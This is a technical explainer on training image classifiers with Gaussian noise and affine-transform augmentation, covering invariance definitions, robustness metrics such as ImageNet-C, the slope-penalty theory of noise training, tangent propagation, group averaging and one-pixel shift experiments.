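# Training on Gaussian noise and affine transforms: how far learned invariance extends and how to test it

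## Noise, affine transforms and the meaning of invariance

Data augmentation means training a neural network on randomly altered copies of its data while keeping the correct labels. A network being trained to recognise cats might receive the same photograph dozens of times, tilted slightly, shifted to the left, or covered in grain like that of a picture taken in poor light, but always labelled "cat". Engineers hope that the network will stop responding to these changes, and often that it will cope with other changes too. A change that should leave the correct label the same is called a perturbation.

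Additive Gaussian noise and affine transforms are among the simplest and most widely used perturbations. Noise changes the value of every pixel without moving the image's content, whereas an affine transform (a shift, rotation, scaling or shear) moves the content and, apart from rounding, preserves its values.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace data augmentation back at least to 1992, when Baird built a generator that computed degraded copies of a given image. AlexNet, the 2012 network that led to the widespread use of deep learning in image recognition, also relied on it. Most of the careful experiments since then concern image classifiers, which assign each image one class from a fixed list.

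### Perturbing one image

To a computer, an image is a list x of N numbers, here between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has N = 150,528 of them. To add Gaussian noise, a program draws N random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, adds one to each value, and clips whatever falls outside the valid range:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + \delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

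The identity matrix I in this formula means that every value receives noise of the same strength and that the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbour. The *GaussianNoise* routine in the PyTorch software library defaults to σ = 0.1. At that setting, a mid-grey pixel of 0.50 lands between 0.40 and 0.60 about two times in three. A pixel of 0.95 that draws +0.08 would reach 1.03, and clipping brings it back to 1. In very bright or very dark areas, the noise that reaches the network is therefore not quite Gaussian, because clipping removes much of one side of it.

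Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) describe a typical recipe in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They add noise to half of each batch (the small group of examples processed in one training step) and leave the other half clean so that the network stays accurate on ordinary images. They either fix σ or pick it at random from a small set of values, and they found that its size was crucial to the result.

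An affine transform acts on positions. It sends the point with coordinates v to

$$v \;\mapsto\; Mv + b$$

where M is a 2×2 matrix and b a shift. With M equal to the identity, the picture just moves by b. A rotation by an angle θ and a scaling by a factor s have the matrices

$$M_{\text{rot}} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{scale}} = \begin{pmatrix} s & 0 \\ 0 & s \end{pmatrix}$$

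Rotating an image by 15° about its centre moves a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre to a position 96.6 pixels to the right and 25.9 pixels up, where there is no pixel. Programs avoid this problem by working backwards from the new image. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual computation, in which a 2×3 matrix (four numbers for the linear part, two for the shift) maps each pixel of the new image to the place in the old image from which its value should come. A scaling factor below 1 in this matrix enlarges the picture, because the new image covers only part of the old one.

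The source point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the program has to interpolate. It can copy the nearest pixel or take a weighted average of the four pixels around the point, which is called bilinear interpolation. For a source point at (96.6, 25.9), the weights are 0.54 for the pixel at (97, 26), 0.36 for (96, 26), 0.06 for (97, 25) and 0.04 for (96, 25). The averaging blurs the picture slightly.

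Some source points lie outside the original image, so rotating a photograph inside a fixed frame leaves four empty corners. PyTorch's *RandomAffine*, which draws a rotation, shift, scale and shear at random from ranges that the user sets, fills such gaps with black by default. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by tiling the image into a mosaic, transforming the mosaic and cutting out the middle. In a test of rotation, the network's input may therefore combine the rotation with some blur and, quite possibly, four black corners, and a change in its output may come from any of the three.

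### Training on the copies

At each training step the program draws a fresh random perturbation t for every example in the batch and then updates the network's weights in the usual way. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising the loss averaged over all the perturbations that might have come up:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\, L(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i) \,\big]$$

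Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, and y_i is the label of image x_i. The perturbation changes x_i but not y_i. No term in the formula compares the outputs on the perturbed and original images; they become similar only because training pushes both towards the same label. For weak noise, the average loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the network's gradients.

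Training a model to be invariant to a transform assumes that the transform leaves the label unchanged. Rusak and colleagues argue that rain, sensor noise or compression does not turn a cat into a dog, so it should not change a model's decision either. Their examples include a self-driving car in a hailstorm. The assumption is less reliable for affine transforms. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) point out that rotation can turn a handwritten 6 into something close to a 9, and that a large shift can push an object out of the frame, leaving the copy with a false label. Their theoretical bound on the gap between training and test error reflects this trade-off. Mild perturbations keep the augmented data close to real data but do little to prevent overfitting, while strong ones do more to prevent overfitting but move the data further from real data.

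Augmentation is also attractive because it takes much less work than photographing every object at every angle and in every light, then labelling the pictures. *ActiveAugment* (2026) attributes the scarcity of large labelled datasets in medical imaging to this work, and *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) does the same for images of damaged pipes. A perturbed copy keeps the label of the original image. In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, random flips and crops raised the test accuracy of a standard network, and the benefit was largest with only half of the training data.

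Augmentation also needs no change to the network. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images through the 2010s, apply the same small filters at every position, which builds in approximate symmetry under shifts but not under rotations. Researchers have designed networks that build in rotational symmetry too, but each further symmetry requires new design work and more computation, while an augmentation takes a line of code. Bouyahia and colleagues note that some recent work on protein folding has replaced built-in symmetry with augmentation. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues regard augmentation as treating a symptom and prefer to average a network's internal responses over all positions, which cut their test network's average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05.

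### Invariance, equivariance and features

A function f is exactly invariant to a set T of perturbations if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every } t \text{ in } T$$

Exact invariance must hold for every transformation in the set and on every possible image, and both requirements matter. If f is exactly invariant to all rotations of up to 15°, rotating an image by 10° leaves the output unchanged, and so does rotating the result by another 10°, because the result is also a possible image. Ignoring interpolation and borders, eighteen such rotations turn the image upside down without changing the output. Exact invariance to small rotations therefore implies invariance to all rotations, so f cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

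Exact invariance to Gaussian noise is even more restrictive. A normal distribution gives some probability, however tiny, to noise of any size, so noise could in principle move any image arbitrarily close to any other. A continuous function whose output stayed exactly the same under every possible draw would therefore have to be constant.

In practice, people want a network to be approximately invariant, meaning that f(t(x)) ≈ f(x) for most inputs and most draws of t. A precise claim of this kind specifies a measure of distance, a tolerance, a population of inputs and a distribution of perturbations, for example "the output moves by less than 0.01 for 99% of test photographs under rotations drawn evenly from −15° to 15°". Training on augmented data achieves nothing stronger, because a network that learns a symmetry from data, instead of having it imposed by design, achieves it only approximately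 (*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2026). The symmetry can become exact in the average over many networks with different random starting weights, but each individual network is still only approximately invariant.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish noise from affine transforms by how they affect the data, rather than the network. Some data keep the same statistics after a transform. For example, a tissue sample under a microscope has no natural "up", so rotating a collection of slides does not change its statistics, and augmentation by rotation uses this symmetry. Adding noise always makes images noisier, so it cannot preserve their statistics. It instead smooths the function that the network learns.

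Equivariance is the looser relation in which the output changes, but in a way that matches the change to the input:

$$f(t(x)) = t'(f(x))$$

If a network outlines a cat in an image and the cat moves ten pixels, the outline should move ten pixels too. Invariance is the special case in which t′, the corresponding transform of the output, leaves the output unchanged.

A classifier can also be invariant without being useful. If it labels every picture "cat", its output stays the same when noise is added, when the picture is rotated, and when the cat is replaced with a lorry. This lack of response to changes in general, including those that matter, is called insensitivity, and measuring stability alone cannot distinguish it from useful invariance.

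Nearly every classifier has two parts, and claims of invariance may refer to either. The feature extractor φ, which is every layer but the last, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, produces 2,048 of them. The final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If the features do not change, neither does the prediction, but the features can change without affecting the prediction. For example, suppose a picture scores 5.1 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog", and rotating it changes the scores to 3.9 and 3.2. The prediction is still "cat", but the features must have changed because the scores did.

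Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) argue in *SEIS* that tests on outputs alone cannot distinguish features that have lost the geometric information from features that keep it in another form. They therefore define equivariance and invariance layer by layer. Features are equivariant if one fixed matrix maps the features of the original image to those of the transformed image, at least approximately, and invariant if that matrix is close to the identity.

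### Two ways to score stability

Accuracy under perturbation is the share of perturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The prediction-change rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under the perturbation, whether or not either prediction is correct, so measuring it requires no labels. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, call it "P(top-1 change)" and measure it after shifting or rescaling the image by a single pixel. They also measure how much the top class's probability changes, because a changed prediction may mean only that two classes were nearly tied.

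Accuracy and prediction-change rate can differ widely. If a network classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and 80 of the same 100 after a rotation, its accuracy is unchanged, but its prediction-change rate may be anything from 0 to 40%. The rate is 40% if the rotation makes 20 correct predictions wrong and 20 wrong ones correct. Conversely, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has a prediction-change rate of zero and an accuracy near chance.

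Real networks also show this split. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested VGG-19, an older convolutional network, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training. With batch normalisation, the network made fewer errors on degraded images, but its predictions were less steady under slight changes. The comparison is imperfect because the degraded images and the slight changes came from separate test sets. The set for slight changes, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which an image shifts, turns, grows or otherwise changes a little from frame to frame. On the scaling sequences, the predictions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

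### ImageNet-C

Researchers have tested most claims about noise training on ImageNet-C, the better-known half of Hendrycks and Dietterich's work. This benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Corruption here means degradation that no adversary has designed.

| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
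| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five severities, from barely visible to ruinous, which makes 75 test conditions. Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet. With E_{s,c} for the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error of a network f is

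$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average corruption error over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with a corruption error of 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

Much of the apparent robustness gain in ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. It misclassifies 23.9% of them, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The relative mCE measures only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images, and on that score ResNet-50 got 105, slightly worse than AlexNet.

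ImageNet-C is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on its 15 test types and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. Gaussian noise is one of the 15, and two others closely resemble it, so the overall mCE of a network trained on Gaussian noise combines results on familiar and unfamiliar corruptions. ImageNet-C does not include shifts or rotations.

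ImageNet-C has also become a weaker benchmark with age. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that image collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression artefacts, so a network trained on such a collection may score well only because the corruptions are familiar. ImageNet-C remains informative mainly for networks whose training data are known.

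### From augmentation to invariance in five steps

Researchers who train models on noise and affine transforms often claim that the models are stable under other changes too. In *MT-Mark*, for example, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an image-watermarking system on only these two and report that it also withstands blur and compression. The argument from augmentation to invariance has five steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

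1. *Training on perturbed copies makes predictions stable under those perturbations.* The averaged loss pushes in this direction, but success is not automatic: Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a case in which fine-tuning on noisy images left a network unable to fit its training data well.

2. *The stability carries to new images.* Training enforces agreement only on copies of the training set. Azulay and Weiss conclude that networks learn invariance for images very similar to typical training images, and not for others.

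3. *The stability lies in the features.* A steady prediction is compatible with features that move a good deal, as long as no other class overtakes the winner. Anyone who reuses the features for a new task, with a new final layer, loses that protection.

4. *It extends to perturbations not used in training.* Here the experiments conflict. Rusak and colleagues obtained large gains on ImageNet-C from well-tuned noise, while earlier work that they cite, with much stronger noise, found no general benefit on unseen corruptions.

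5. *It holds when an adversary chooses the perturbation.* Accuracy under perturbation and the prediction-change rate are averages over random draws. An adversary looks for the worst case within some limit on size, and a network that is right on 999,999 draws in a million still offers one that will do.

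## What training on perturbed copies penalises

Algebra settles much of step 1, the claim that training on perturbed copies makes predictions stable under the same perturbations. Take a model with a single numerical output f(x), a label y and the squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)². Perturbing x at random makes the output random too, with some mean m and variance V. The average squared distance of a random number from a fixed target equals the squared distance of its mean from the target plus its variance, so the average loss over the perturbed copies x̃ is

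$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\big(f(\tilde x)-y\big)^2 \;=\; \tfrac12(m-y)^2 + \tfrac12 V$$

Suppose a model outputs 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 for an image with label 1 rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The mean output is 0.7 and the variance is 0.035. If the loss is half the squared error, it averages 0.0625 over the four copies, of which 0.045 comes from the error of the mean output and 0.0175 from the variation between outputs.

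This identity is exact for noise, rotations and any other perturbation, however strong. Training on perturbed copies penalises instability together with errors of fit. If making the model more stable would increase the fit error by more than it reduces the instability penalty, the best model stays somewhat unstable.

### Weak noise and the slope penalty

For weak Gaussian noise δ, a Taylor expansion shows which property of the model produces the variance:

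$$f(x+\delta) \;\approx\; f(x) + \nabla f\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The gradient ∇f lists the slope of the output with respect to each input value, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The noise has mean zero, variance σ² at each input value and no correlation between values. The middle term therefore averages to zero and contributes a variance of σ²‖∇f‖². The last term shifts the mean output by (σ²/2)Δf, where Δf, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂x_i². Putting both into the identity and dropping everything of order σ⁴ gives

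$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 \;\approx\; \tfrac12(f-y)^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|\nabla f\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(f-y)\,\Delta f$$

The first term is the clean loss. The slope term is never negative, and it is zero only where the output is flat in every direction. The curvature term can have either sign. If f curves upwards around x, like the bottom of a bowl, noisy copies produce higher outputs on average than the clean input. That raises the loss if the output was too high and lowers it if the output was too low. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, warn that noise can therefore encourage strong curvature while a model's outputs are still systematically above or below their targets.

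The curvature term is zero if the model fits the label exactly, because f − y is then zero, or if f is locally linear, because Δf is then zero. A network built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, is piecewise linear, so Δf is zero inside each piece. Curvature matters again if the noise is strong enough to move inputs into a neighbouring piece.

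Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, found a weaker condition for neglecting the curvature term. Suppose the same input can come with different labels, as in repeated noisy measurements. The best model then outputs the average label at each x, to within an error of order σ². Averaged over the labels, f − y is of order σ², so the curvature term is of order σ⁴ and negligible beside the slope term, even if individual labels lie far from the output. The argument assumes a very large dataset, a flexible enough network and training that reaches the minimum. Image collections usually have one label per image, so the average label is that label, and the curvature term vanishes only where the network fits its training data.

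The remaining terms are the clean loss and the penalty (σ²/2)‖∇f‖². Penalties on squared derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisers, after Andrey Tikhonov, who used them to stabilise problems in which small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w and the penalty becomes (σ²/2)‖w‖², the penalty used in ridge regression. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) describes the penalties from input noise as "related to, but distinct from" those of regularisation. This is more careful than equating the two when the curvature term has not vanished.

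Published versions of the expansion disagree about one constant. Bishop's formula gives the curvature term half the weight it has above, and so does the one in Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*. Rifai and colleagues give the two terms equal weight. A case with an exact answer decides the matter. With f(x) = x², y = 0 and x = 1, the average of ½(1 + δ)⁴ is

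$$\tfrac12 + 3\sigma^2 + \tfrac32\sigma^4$$

Here the slope and the second derivative are both 2, so the slope term contributes 2σ² and the curvature term σ², for the correct total of 3σ². With the halved constant in the curvature term, the total would be 2.5σ². The error does not affect Bishop's conclusion, because the curvature term drops out.

### How well the penalty describes real training

If the algebra holds in practice, penalising slopes directly should work about as well as adding noise. Rifai and colleagues tried both on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The error rate was 1.82% for a plain network, 1.33% for one trained with noise, and 1.31% for one trained with an explicit slope penalty. The last two differ by only two of the 10,000 test images. On USPS, a smaller collection of digits, both methods cut the error from 5.74% to 4.85%. These results match the theory's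 prediction, though equal error rates do not prove that the two networks compute the same function. Rifai and colleagues also combined the methods by evaluating the slope penalty at noisy inputs, which adds a penalty on curvature. This reduced the MNIST error slightly further, to 1.19%.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, compared the slope penalty with the sum of all the terms the approximation leaves out. They added noise to the input and every hidden layer. In six-layer networks, the penalty was larger than that sum at each of 250 random starting points, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with the penalty instead of the noise had test losses similar to those of networks trained with the noise throughout training. They measured the omitted terms only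 at the start of training, when a wide network behaves most like a linear function of its input.

Classifiers rarely use squared error. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, a score z and a probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), the slope penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|^2$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model predicts a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 when it predicts 0.99, so the same slope is penalised about 25 times less at the confident prediction. A network could even shrink this penalty by multiplying all its scores by a large number, since p(1 − p) falls faster than the squared slope grows. This does not work under full noise training, because some noisy copies land on the wrong side of the decision boundary and larger scores increase the loss on them. The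 small-noise formula leaves out these rare, large perturbations.

### A model with two inputs

A slope penalty makes a model's output less sensitive to its input overall, but it does not make the output independent of any particular input feature. A model small enough to solve by hand shows this. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input be the pair (y, 0.1y). Either number determines the label, but the first is ten times as large. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its sign is the predicted class.

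Training adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to both inputs. The model is linear, so the expansion is exact, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.25\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w = (1, 0.1)/1.26 = (0.794, 0.079). The weights (0, 10) fit the clean data perfectly, because 10 × 0.1y = y, but they amplify any noise on the second input tenfold.

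| | Noise-trained weights (0.794, 0.079) | Rival weights (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the clean input with y = 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Variance of the output under the training noise | 0.16 | 25 |
| Wrong sign under the training noise | 2.2% | 42% |
| Output for y = 1 after shifting the first input by −1.2 | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Output for y = 1 after shifting the second input by −0.2 | 0.79 | −1.00 |

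As expected from step 1, noise training reduces the variance of the output to 0.16, compared with 25 for the rival, but the output on clean data is 0.80 instead of 1. The variance is lower because the trained model relies mainly on the first input, where the signal is strong enough to read with a gentle slope.

That reliance becomes a weakness if something shifts the first input systematically. A shift of −1.2 turns (1, 0.1) into (−0.2, 0.1), and the noise-trained model outputs −0.15, the wrong class. The rival is invariant to changes in the first input, so it still outputs 1. The training noise shifts the first input by −1.2 or lower less than 1% of the time, which is too rare to change the solution much.

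### Noise that favours some directions

Noise need not be equally strong in every direction. Let it have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose entries give the variance of the noise on each input value and the correlations between values. For a model with several outputs, collect the slopes in the Jacobian J, with one row per output. The noise moves the outputs by about Jδ, and half the average squared length of this movement is

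$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J\,\Sigma\,J^\top\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With Σ = σ²I this is the earlier slope penalty. If the noise has no component along some direction, a slope in that direction costs nothing, however steep it is. Training therefore buys stability only in the directions that the noise covers.

Under this rule, the best solution for the two-input model changes if only the first input receives noise, even though the data and the loss function stay the same. With σ still at 0.5, the penalty is ½ · 0.25 · w₁². The rival weights (0, 10) now have zero slope along the noisy direction and fit the data exactly, so their loss is zero and they are the unique best solution.

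In images, the correlation of a perturbation across pixels matters as much as its strength. Suppose each training copy is brightened or darkened by a random amount, the same at every pixel, with standard deviation 0.1. The penalty then acts only on the sum of the slopes over all pixels, and a model can avoid it by balancing positive slopes against negative ones. Independent pixel noise of the same strength penalises each slope separately but barely changes the overall brightness. It shifts the mean of the 150,528 values in a standard colour picture by about 0.1/√150,528, or 0.00026. Fog and contrast changes also affect many pixels together, and noise training has made some networks worse on both.

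*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tries to shape the noise deliberately when training a decoder of imagined speech. It uses 12,000 recordings of the magnetic fields around one person's head, made while that person imagined the digits 0 to 9. Eye movements and heartbeats contaminate these recordings. The method splits each recording into statistically independent components, subtracts those that match separately measured eye and heart signals, and adds back the eye and heart signals from another, randomly chosen trial at a realistic strength. In the theory, Σ is then the covariance of these artefacts, so training penalises the decoder's response to eye and heart signals but not to brain activity.

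The results support the method only weakly. With ten trials averaged together, artefact augmentation raised the accuracy of EEGNet, a small convolutional network for brain signals, from 73.0% to 76.3%. The abstract reports a larger gain of 4.7 points. White noise reached 74.7%, and with standard errors of just over one point, the difference between the two kinds of noise may be due to chance. In a simpler network, white noise did slightly better, at 57.8% against 57.4%. On single trials, the artefacts did not help EEGNet. The theory also predicts that the decoder's slopes along the artefact directions fall, which accuracy alone cannot establish. Measuring how far the output moves when an artefact is added would test this directly.

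### Small rotations and shifts

A small affine transform is a perturbation with an extremely narrow covariance. Rotate an image x by a small angle α. Every pixel value changes at some rate per degree, and these rates together form a list as long as the image itself, the tangent vector τ. To first order,

$$t_\alpha(x) \approx x + \alpha\,\tau, \qquad f(t_\alpha(x)) \approx f(x) + \alpha\,\nabla f\cdot\tau$$

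If α is random with mean zero and variance s², half the variance of the output is (s²/2)(∇f·τ)². This is the covariance formula with Σ = s²ττᵀ. It depends on f only through its slope along τ, so it does not penalise steep responses to changes perpendicular to τ. There is again a curvature term proportional to f − y, which vanishes where the model fits the label. Elsewhere it may not vanish even if f is locally linear, because the rotated images follow a curved path through image space.

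In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues turned this observation into a training method. They compute τ by rotating the image slightly, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle. Instead of training on rotated copies, they add the squared slope along τ to the loss, with an adjustable weight. Six tangent vectors are enough for all small affine changes: two for shifts and one each for rotation, uniform scaling and two kinds of stretching. For example, a model that is flat along the horizontal and vertical shift directions is also flat along every diagonal, because the tangent vector of a diagonal shift is a weighted sum of the other two.

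Simard and colleagues prefer the direct penalty because slightly distorted copies are so similar to their originals that each adds little information, which slows learning. On a toy problem, a function of one variable with three flat stretches, the direct penalty gave stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on copies. The direct penalty can also have a large weight while the distortion stays infinitesimal. With copies, the only way to strengthen the penalty is to distort the images more, and the label stays correct only under moderate distortion. The speed comparison used a network with 20 hidden units, so it is weak evidence about modern training.

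Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for affine copies, because random noise in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any few directions fixed in advance. In a picture with 150,528 values, the six affine directions contain on average 0.004% of the squared length of the noise, so the noise penalises slopes along them only weakly. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, shifting the picture by one pixel moves it about 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19 in the space of images. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it only 0.1 along the same direction, equivalent to a shift of 1/194 of a pixel. On this linear estimate, random shifts with a standard deviation of one pixel penalise the slope along that direction about 38,000 times as heavily as the noise does. Conversely, training on affine copies leaves the slopes in the other 150,522 directions unpenalised.

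### Noise that stays on the data surface

The same geometry gives a reason to doubt that noise is a good augmentation. Natural images make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and many researchers picture them as lying near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Noise almost always pushes an image off this surface, into regions where no real image occurs. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore compare ordinary noise with three kinds adapted to the surface. The first keeps only the component tangent to the surface, so that training penalises only the slope along it. The second follows the shortest path along the surface in the direction of that tangent noise. The third takes many small random steps on the surface.

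The methods were tested on two-dimensional surfaces in three-dimensional space, using a small network trained on up to 200 points and the best noise strength for each method. On the Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, ordinary noise left the error unchanged. Tangent noise cut it to 62% of the no-noise level, and the two methods that stay on the surface cut it to 47% and 46%. Neighbouring layers of the roll are close together in space but far apart along the sheet, so ordinary noise can move a point towards a layer where the correct answer is quite different.

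On the other five surfaces, including a sphere and two rings, no kind of noise made a difference clearly larger than the variation between runs. The advantage thus appeared only on the surface where points far apart along the sheet come close in space. These experiments are also hard to extrapolate to photographs. In three dimensions, two-thirds of the squared length of Gaussian noise lies along a two-dimensional surface, far more than the tiny fraction expected for photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues expect larger differences in higher dimensions but did not test this, and their best methods need an explicit description of the surface, which nobody has for natural images.

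### Where the small-perturbation theory stops

The expansion assumes that the noise is small compared with the distance over which the model's slope changes appreciably. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the neglected term (3/2)σ⁴ makes up 0.5% of the increase in loss at σ = 0.1 and a third of it at σ = 1. The assumption is hard to meet for images. Noise with σ = 0.1 looks like mild grain, yet it moves an image of 150,528 values a total distance of about 39. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) show in *Noise Injection* that how good the approximation is depends on how smooth the network is globally, not only near the training points. They also relate noise training to the spread of heat. Averaging over Gaussian noise blurs the loss as a function of the input, just as heat flow evens out the temperature of a material, and the slope and curvature terms describe only the start of that process.

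A function can also be perfectly flat at every training image and change abruptly just beside it. As Rifai and colleagues note, a penalty on the slope guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves. Training on noisy copies is stronger in this respect, because the copies sample the neighbourhood and would reveal the abrupt change. It still controls only an average over the neighbourhood, so guarantees for the worst point, such as certified radii, need a different argument.

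The small-perturbation approximation breaks down even sooner for affine transforms. Shifting a pattern of alternating black and white columns by one pixel produces its negative, and shifting it by two pixels restores the original, whereas the tangent approximation keeps moving away from the original in a straight line. Simard and colleagues blur their digits slightly before computing tangent vectors so that small shifts change the image more gradually. For rotations of up to 15°, the exact identity still gives the penalty as half the variance of the output over the whole range of angles, but no formula in terms of local slopes describes it.

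### Averaging over a whole group of transforms

Chen and colleagues study this larger-scale average with group theory. A set of transforms is a group if applying any two in succession gives another member of the set and every member has an inverse in the set. The four quarter turns form a group, and so do all rotations about the centre. Rotations of up to 15° do not, because two of them can add up to 30°. The images that a group can produce from x make up the orbit of x, and the orbit average of a model is its mean output over them:

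$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\, f(g x)$$

When the transforms form a group, this average is exactly invariant, even if f is unstable. The model that outputs 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 for the four quarter turns of an image has an orbit average of 0.7. Turning the image by a quarter turn first only reorders the four outputs. An average over angles from −15° to 15° lacks this property, because turning the image by 10° shifts the range to −5° to 25°.

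If the transforms also leave the statistics of the data unchanged, Chen and colleagues prove that the orbit average has the same mean over the data as f and a variance that is smaller by exactly the average variance within orbits:

$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX)$$

Likewise, averaging an estimate over all transformed versions of a dataset leaves its bias unchanged and cannot increase its variance. Small-noise theory describes how training flattens a model, but it has no equivalent of this group result, which explains why averaging over a true symmetry makes learning from limited data more reliable.

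Augmentation, however, averages the loss over the group rather than the model's output, so the trained network is only approximately invariant. An engineer who wants the exact invariance of the orbit average has to run the network on all four rotated copies at test time and average the outputs, which takes four times the computation. For squared error and other convex losses, the loss of the averaged output is never higher than the average loss that augmentation minimises. In the example, averaging the outputs lowers the loss from 0.0625 to 0.045.

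The benefit shrinks when the symmetry is only approximate. Upside-down cats are rare in photographs, so averaging over all rotations gives weight to images that the model will rarely be given. Chen and colleagues show that averaging then introduces a bias, and that augmentation helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs this bias. They bound the bias using a measure of the distance between the original and transformed data. Bouyahia and colleagues relate their trade-off between mild and strong perturbations to a simpler measure, the "group diameter", the largest distance that any of the transforms can move an input.

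## Shifts, rotations and scalings on new images

Training on perturbed copies controls a model's behaviour around its training images. Step 2 of the argument assumes that this stability extends to new images, and shifts are a convenient way to test that. Most image classifiers train on random crops. At each step, the program cuts a rectangle of random size and position out of a photograph and resizes it to fit the network, so over a training run the network receives many slightly shifted copies of every photograph. If step 2 held in full, shifting a new photograph by one pixel would not change the prediction.

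### One-pixel changes

Azulay and Weiss ran this test on convolutional networks of the late 2010s. They took six networks that others had already trained, three from the Keras software library and three from PyTorch, and gave each of them 1,000 ImageNet images before and after a change of one pixel. They made the change in four ways:

- *Crop.* Choose a random square from the photograph, as in training, and resize it to the network's input size. Then move the square by one pixel diagonally and repeat.
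- *Black frame.* Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and move it by one pixel.
- *Filled frame.* Do the same, but fill the frame with colours that continue those of the photograph.
- *Rescaling.* Leave the small photograph in its black frame and enlarge it from 100 to 101 pixels.

A person cannot see the difference in any of the four cases, but the networks often changed their predictions:

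| Network | Library | Prediction-change rate, crop | Prediction-change rate, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

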